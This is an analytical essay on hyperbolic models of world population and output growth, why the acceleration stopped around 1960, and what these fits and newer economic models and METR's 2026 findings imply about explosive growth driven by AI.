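Kapitza described the end of the hyperbola without modelling families or inventors. On a hyperbola with B = 1, the yearly increase in population is C/(t_c − t)², where C is a constant. In 1996 Kapitza added a constant to the denominator:

dN/dt = C / [(t_c − t)² + τ²]

The constant τ is a length of time, and he linked it to the length of a human life. His reasoning was that a population can't change substantially much faster than the people in it are born, grow up and die. Centuries before t_c, τ² is negligible and the equation gives the old hyperbola. Close to t_c it keeps the yearly increase finite, at a maximum of C/τ². The solution is

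N = (C/τ)·arccot((t_c − t)/τ)

where arccot is the inverse of the cotangent. As time passes, arccot rises from 0 towards π, so population levels off at πC/τ. It reaches exactly half that number at t_c.

Kapitza's 1996 constants were C = 186 billion person-years, τ = 42 years and t_c = 2007. They give a final population of 13.9 billion.

| Year | Kapitza's curve (billions) | Estimate or United Nations projection (billions) |
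|---|---|---|
| 1950 | 2.8 | 2.5 |
| 1970 | 3.8 | 3.7 |
| 1990 | 5.3 | 5.3 |
| 2000 | 6.2 | 6.2 |
| 2010 | 7.3 | 7.0 |
| 2020 | 8.3 | 7.9 |
| 2026 | 8.8 | 8.3 |
| 2100 | 12.0 | 10.2 |

The curve is quite good as a thirty-year forecast. It is about 6% too high in 2026, whereas von Foerster's equation gives more than 200 billion people for the start of that year. But the gap between the curve and the actual population is widening. The curve adds 88 million people in 2026, while DataReportal's *Digital 2026* gives the actual increase over the year to October 2025 as 69 million.

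The curve also puts the slowdown too late. Its percentage growth peaks at 1.7% in about 1989, but actual growth peaked above 2% in the 1960s. Its yearly increase climbs to 105 million in 2007, while the actual increase averaged about 85 million between 1975 and 2020.

Kapitza thought that the slowdown came from the internal dynamics of the human population, not from shortages of food or land. His equation doesn't identify those dynamics. It can be rewritten without the date, as

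dN/dt = (C/τ²)·sin²(τN/C)

For small N the sine is nearly equal to τN/C, which gives the hyperbolic N²/C. But nothing known about births and deaths explains why growth should then follow a sine down to zero. A lifespan gives a reason for the acceleration to stop. It doesn't require population to level off, let alone at 13.9 billion, and it doesn't explain why people chose smaller families.

### Did resource limits end the acceleration?

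Growth had to slow eventually because of biology and the size of the Earth, but scarce resources didn't necessarily cause the slowdown that began in the 1960s.

It is easy to add a limit to the 1960 equation. The blog post *Verhulst correction to Doomsday model* multiplies the hyperbolic growth term by

1 − (N/M)^μ

where M is the largest population the Earth can support and μ controls how suddenly the limit takes effect. The curve levels off at M. Its author found that many different constants gave a reasonable fit, so a good fit says little about the true limit.

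Growth rates are more informative. With B = 1 and μ = 1, the growth rate peaks when population is half of its limit, M. The actual growth rate peaked when there were about 3.3 billion people, so the limit would be 6.6 billion, which the world passed about twenty years ago. A smaller μ allows a higher limit, but with B = 1 the limit is at most 2.72 times the population when the growth rate peaked, or about 9 billion. That is below the United Nations projection.

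Zaccone and Trachenko (2025), in *Global population crisis scenarios predicted by the most general dynamic model*, borrowed an equation from the physics of glass. The growth rate is

e^(Ky)/τ

where y is population relative to the start of the period, K is a constant and τ is again a timescale. When K is positive, growth accelerates and population becomes infinite at a finite date, which could have been as early as 2053. When K is negative, growth slows as population rises. They found that K changed from 0.072 to −0.032 around 1970, and suggest that better education may be the reason.

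The equation describes the change but doesn't explain it, because nothing in it makes K change sign. It also misses most of the slowdown. With Zaccone and Trachenko's constants for the period since 1970, the equation's growth rate falls only from about 1.33% to 1.28% by 2023, while actual growth fell from about 2% to 0.9%. Extended to 2260, the curve reaches 74 billion people, which they call unsustainable.

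In the paper's most alarming scenario, a war, a pandemic or a climate disaster suddenly makes the Earth's limit on population matter, with the limit set at 2 billion people. The paper says that population then halves by 2064. It also says that the fall takes 29 years, which is about what the equation gives, but a crisis starting in 2025 would then halve the population by the mid-2050s. The result follows almost entirely from the assumed limit, which the world's population passed in 1927. Because the population is already four times that limit, the equation makes it shrink by about 4% a year from the start.

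The way growth slowed is the best evidence against scarcity as the cause. If people had been running out of food or land, incomes would have fallen and death rates risen, as in Malthus's theory. Instead, fertility fell while people were getting richer and living longer, and it fell early in some of the world's best-fed countries. Resource limits could still matter later, as in Roodman's simulated collapse, but they do not explain why population left the curve when it did.

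### A pause or a lasting change?

Roodman argues that the steady growth of the past century might be temporary. Theory explains acceleration more easily than constant growth, so he thinks it is hard to rule out that the steady period is a "century-scale deviation" from acceleration, or the start of a long slowdown.

The acceleration has paused before. Kremer's figures show a pause between 1000 BCE and 800 CE, after which growth accelerated again. Someone writing in 800 CE could reasonably have concluded that the acceleration was over.

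The recent pause differs from earlier ones in two ways. First, it came when the fitted curves were changing fastest. In the doomsday equation, population doubles more than three times between 1960 and 2020, so sixty years off the curve now is a much bigger failure of the fit than several centuries off it in antiquity. Second, the earlier pauses left the Malthusian loop intact. After plagues and wars, survivors still had larger families when their incomes rose, whereas today higher incomes generally go with smaller families.

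A simple return to the old curve is unlikely, because prosperity would have to raise birth rates again, and there is little sign of this in the fertility figures. Growth could still accelerate without this if something other than a larger population turned extra output into extra research, as advanced AI might.

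## What do the fits imply about growth driven by AI?

In 2019 the blogger Scott Alexander published the essay *1960: The Year the Singularity Was Cancelled*. He argued that AI could restore the broken loop between people and ideas, because money could buy AI systems that do research. He credited the idea to Paul Christiano. The essay helped bring the fits into debates about AI, and Roodman and his colleague Tom Davidson followed it with longer studies.

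In the restored loop, part of the world's output goes to computers and electricity. The computers run AI systems that do research, which improves technology, and other work, which produces goods and services. Both raise output, and the higher output pays for more computers.

The arithmetic is similar to that of the old loop. If keeping one person alive costs m dollars a year, the Malthusian population is output divided by m. If an AI system that can replace a worker costs c dollars a year, the number of such systems is the spending on them divided by c. But m hardly changed for thousands of years, while c falls as chips and software improve. Computers also take much less time to build than children take to grow up.

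### Reading a date for AI off Roodman's curve

Davidson used Roodman's fit to estimate when world output would grow by 30% a year, about ten times its recent rate. The model gave a 50% chance of this happening by 2043, a few years before its median singularity date. He didn't trust the 2043 date, partly because the model's 7% growth rate for 2020 was already far too high.

Growth in the richest countries is about 2% a year. Going from 2% to 7% takes 1.8 doublings of the growth rate, and going from 7% to 24% takes another 1.8. In the model, half of the acceleration from 2% to 24% is therefore already complete. That half is also the slower one, because on a hyperbola each doubling of the growth rate takes less time than the one before.

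When Davidson forced the model's growth in 2020 down to 2%, the median date for 30% growth moved to 2110 or later. When he used 3.5%, roughly the world average over the previous 20 years, the date moved to about 2075. He didn't claim that these versions were better, because recent growth may have been unusually slow.

His more basic objection was that the model relies on extra output leading to extra people, which stopped happening in about 1880. He preferred the models in which ideas get harder to find, since they explain both the acceleration and its end. If advanced AI made extra output lead to extra researchers again, he would trust Roodman's projections more. The curve could then be a guide to what might happen after such AI arrives, but not to when it would arrive.

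The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo used Roodman's graph to estimate when "transformative" AI would arrive. He defined this as software that makes the world economy grow ten times as fast, so that output more than doubles within four years. Measuring the graph with a ruler, he found that output on the median path doubles between 2037 and 2040. His estimate was therefore about 2037, with a 20% chance by 2030 and a 10% chance by 2027. The two earlier dates assume that 10% of paths reach infinite output by 2037, but Roodman's formula gives only about 5% by 2039.

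Kokotajlo warned at the start that nobody should use the model to predict AI, since methods based on AI itself use more relevant information. He thought the exercise was mainly useful for rebutting the claim that such a change would be unprecedented. He also noticed that the predicted singularity date kept getting later, and suggested a later median date and a wider range.

Another large rise in the growth rate is plausible because the rate has already risen greatly, whether it followed a single hyperbolic law or Hanson's separate growth modes. The date of the next rise depends on when machines can do most research and other work, and ten thousand years of population and output estimates contain no information about that.

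### The case for explosive growth

*Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson, 2021) defines explosive growth as more than 30% a year. At that rate the world economy would double every two to three years, compared with every 20 to 30 years since 1900 (Davidson's summary, *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth*, 2021).

Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) reviewed three arguments for explosive growth from AI and nine objections in *Explosive growth from AI automation*. They report that Davidson tentatively gave such growth a 30% chance of happening this century if sufficiently advanced AI is developed.

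Their main argument is about returns to scale. Suppose output is

Y = A·K^β

where A is technology and K stands for all the inputs that investment can increase. Today K means machines and buildings. If AI could replace workers, K would include labour too. Technology follows Kremer's extended invention equation, with research spending in place of people. When that spending grows steadily, technology eventually grows r times as fast, where

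r = ψ/(1 − φ)

Erdil and Besiroglu use an r of 0.32, based on Bloom and colleagues' evidence from the United States. Doubling both K and research spending eventually multiplies output by 2^(β + r).

| Inputs that investment can increase | β | Growth in output after a doubling |
|---|---|---|
| Machines and buildings only | 0.3 | 1.5-fold |
| The threshold for acceleration | 0.68 | 2-fold |
| Everything, including labour | 1 | 2.5-fold |

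When β + r is above 1, output more than doubles, so investment does too, and growth accelerates. The usual reason for setting β to 1 is that adding a second copy of every factory and worker should double output. Human workers can't be copied this way, which is why growth doesn't accelerate in the first row.

This loop need not follow the historical curve. With β = 1 and ψ = 1, K grows at a rate proportional to K^r, and output is proportional to K^(1 + r). The scale effect B is then r/(1 + r), or about 0.24, less than half of Roodman's 0.55. An economy growing at 3% with that B is 139 years from a singularity by the time-left rule. AI could first cause a jump in growth, but the size of that jump would depend on the technology rather than the curve.

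The second argument needs no technological progress. If firms can build AI workers, the labour force can grow as fast as investment allows. Erdil and Besiroglu calculated that output would grow by more than 30% a year if the cost of an AI worker was below

$150,000 × s^(10/7)

where s is the share of output that people invest. From one estimate of the computing done by a human brain, 10^15 operations a second, they put the cost at $15,000. The required share is then 20%, which is within the normal historical range.

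The $15,000 appears to cover only one year of computing, however, while the formula needs the full cost of a worker that lasts several years. At their chip prices, three years of hardware and electricity cost about $37,500 per worker, which raises the required share to 38%. The estimate of how much computing the brain does matters even more. If the brain does ten times as much as they assume, people would have to invest all output, even by their own figures. Hardware prices were halving about every two and a half years, though, so the required share would be lower if such AI arrives later.

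### Tasks that machines cannot do

The third argument applies even if AI never learns to do everything. Suppose people still have to do a fraction f of all tasks, while machines do the rest at almost no cost. Workers and other resources then move to the remaining tasks, each of which gets 1/f times as much as before. Output rises by a factor of

(1/f)^(1/(1 − σ))

Here σ is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily plenty of one thing makes up for a shortage of another. When σ is below 1, the scarce tasks hold back the whole economy, and more so the lower σ is.

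| Share of tasks that people must do | σ = 1/3 | σ = 1/2 | σ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 8-fold | 16-fold | 102-fold |
| 10% | 32-fold | 100-fold | 2,200-fold |
| 1% | 1,000-fold | 10,000-fold | 4.6-million-fold |

Growth of 30% a year takes about eight years to raise output 8-fold and 18 years to raise it 100-fold. Explosive growth is therefore possible while people still do a good deal of the work, if automation happens quickly. Erdil and Besiroglu consider 0.7 realistic for σ and 1/3 pessimistic. They rely partly on estimates of how easily American firms replace workers with machines, which may be a poor guide to how tasks would combine in a largely automated economy. The formula also assumes unlimited machine output on the automated tasks, but Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that all the world's computers in 2023 could have run at most about 100 million simulated workers.

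Economists have since concentrated on the tasks that remain after automation. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) summarises work by Charles Jones, who argues that research steps that are hard to improve will limit the effect of AI on new ideas. According to *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026), a 2026 model by Jones and Christopher Tonetti predicts explosive growth only if automation removes every "weak link" in production. The paper adds another weak link, people checking the work of machines, and argues that even if AI did 99% of the work, the remaining 1%, human oversight, would prevent a singularity.

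The table shows why this conclusion is compatible with Erdil and Besiroglu's. The disagreement is partly about what counts as explosive growth. If 1% of tasks remain unautomated and σ is 1/3, output can't become infinite, but it can rise a thousandfold, enough for 26 years of 30% annual growth.

*Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) considers physical work, which machines often find harder than calculation. It uses the economist Pascual Restrepo's definition of a bottleneck, which is a task where unlimited growth in output requires unlimited growth in either the amount of the task done or the value of doing a little more of it. If computing power is limited, people may keep physical jobs because automating them costs too much. If it is unlimited, human work is sure to remain only if some essential physical task is impossible to automate at any cost.

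*Bridging Distant Ideas* describes a 2026 model that, unlike some other newer models, allows a singularity despite bottlenecks, as long as automation advances fast enough.

### Slow investment, regulation and resources

Some tasks may take far more computing and data to automate than others, which would spread the gains over a long time. A 10,000-fold rise in output over 80 years averages only 12% a year. Erdil and Besiroglu think that 30 to 40 years is the longest plausible delay. The same rise over 40 years still averages only 26% a year, so their reply also depends on growth being fastest near the end. They argue that it would be, because automating the last tasks removes the last bottlenecks, which makes those tasks the most valuable to automate.

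Factories, power stations and robots also take time to build. China's economy has grown by about 10% a year for long periods and by about 15% in its best years. Explosive growth would require the whole world economy to grow twice as fast as China did in those best years. Erdil and Besiroglu find this believable if AI helps with the building, but no large economy has grown that fast.

They also think regulation is unlikely to stop explosive growth, because governments would give up too much wealth and military power. They cite Britain's ban on the export of machinery and the emigration of skilled workers, which smugglers defeated between the 1780s and the 1840s. The example shows how hard it is to stop a technology from spreading abroad, but it is weaker evidence about rules on how people use AI at home, such as a requirement for human supervision in hospitals and courts.

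They estimate that energy use could rise about a thousandfold before it matched the sunlight reaching the Earth, and that built-up land could expand nearly a hundredfold. Land and energy would therefore stop growth eventually, but perhaps not before it became explosive. They also looked for bottlenecks in the historical record. Growth rates have risen about thirtyfold since the farming era, and one bottleneck, population, has appeared in that time. From this, a simple statistical rule gives a 40% chance that another will appear before growth speeds up another tenfold. With only one past case, that figure is little more than a guess, and they settled on a lower one.

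Erdil and Besiroglu rated each of the nine objections unlikely or very unlikely to prevent explosive growth. But if five of them each had an independent 20% chance of being right, the chance that at least one was right would be 67%. They argue that the objections are related, which makes this chance smaller, and conclude that explosive growth this century is about as likely as not if AI can do nearly all tasks. Their introduction gives the same odds that such AI will both arrive and cause explosive growth. The two estimates are consistent only if they consider such AI almost certain to arrive.

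### A growth spiral as a danger

In *The Industrial Revolution Reconsidered*, the economist Wim Naudé (2026) sees the same history as a warning. He compares growth since 1700 to a cancer, which multiplies until it reaches a "lethal burden" and kills its host. He fits world output from 1750 to 2023 with a constant growth rate of 1.84% a year rather than a hyperbola, so his fit averages out the acceleration and gives no singularity date.

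Naudé bases his deadline on the heat released by energy use. Nearly all the energy people use ends up warming their surroundings, and a warmer planet radiates energy in proportion to the fourth power of its temperature. Raising the average temperature from 15°C to 100°C would take about 220,000 terawatts of extra heat, or 12,000 times the roughly 18 terawatts the world uses now. Naudé supposes that a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people, raises economic growth to 35% a year and that energy use grows 0.9 times as fast. The oceans would then boil after 30 years. He usually gives 26 years, because one line of the calculation uses 0.35 for energy growth where it should use 0.315.

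On the same assumptions, waste heat would warm the planet by 1°C after about 14 years, so serious trouble would come long before the oceans boiled. But Naudé is wrong to say the result holds even with entirely renewable energy. The Earth already absorbs most of the sunlight that solar panels would collect, so using it for power adds little heat. Nuclear fusion or fission would add heat. The calculation is a good reason to think growth of 35% a year can't last many decades while it depends on energy. It doesn't show that people would keep going until the growth killed them, and the comparison with cancer adds no evidence that they would.

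### Faster AI research in 2026

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) now provides direct evidence on one link in the proposed loop, from AI to research. METR is an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, and Anthropic is a leading AI company. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), a small team spent 11 weeks studying internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. The team estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. Faster growth in computing power for training did not explain the change. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI.

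*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports an uncertainty range of about 1.3 to 3 times the earlier pace (March 2024 to October 2025). The estimate falls to 1.4 times the earlier pace when METR includes models from other companies. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check much of the reasoning.

Doubling the pace of AI progress probably took far more than twice the research effort. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) attributes better models to better software and more computing power. If computing power grows no faster than before, software has to improve two to three times as fast for overall progress to double. Software research needs both researchers' work and computers for experiments. If the two matter equally, progress rises only with the square root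 of the work, so the work must increase four- to ninefold. Ideas also become harder to find as progress speeds up, so Cotra roughly estimates that the work has increased tenfold. Anthropic's staff informally report an increase of about twelvefold.

These figures suggest that the link is real but that its returns diminish steeply. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists the inputs that could hold it back, including human judgement, data, and computing power for experiments and training. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) compares more efficient software to population growth in the older loop. Population growth increased human labour, and more efficient software increases AI labour by letting the same computers run more AI researchers. Without these efficiency gains, the number of AI researchers stays fixed, and progress slows as ideas get harder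 to find.

METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. Cotra notes that a naive extrapolation, in which each speed-up produces the next, leads to superintelligence within a year. This forecast uses measurements of AI research, so it has better evidence for its mechanism than Roodman's curve does when applied to AI. But like a hyperbola drawn through two points, it relies on very little data, and a single observed doubling of the pace is weak evidence of how quickly the next will come.

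AP (2026) summarised METR's finding as Anthropic developing its AI about twice as quickly as a year earlier. That describes scores on tests at one company, mostly on tasks with clear answers, whereas world output covers everything the world produces, and forecasters expect it to grow by only about 3% in 2026. The pace of AI development and the growth of world output can differ widely for some time, because an industry that makes up 1% of the world economy and doubles in size within a year adds only one percentage point to world growth. For AI to raise growth to 30%, it would have to increase production across most of the economy, including farming, construction and care. An early sign would be a year in which world output grew by more than 7.3%, the highest rate since 1950 in Roodman's data.
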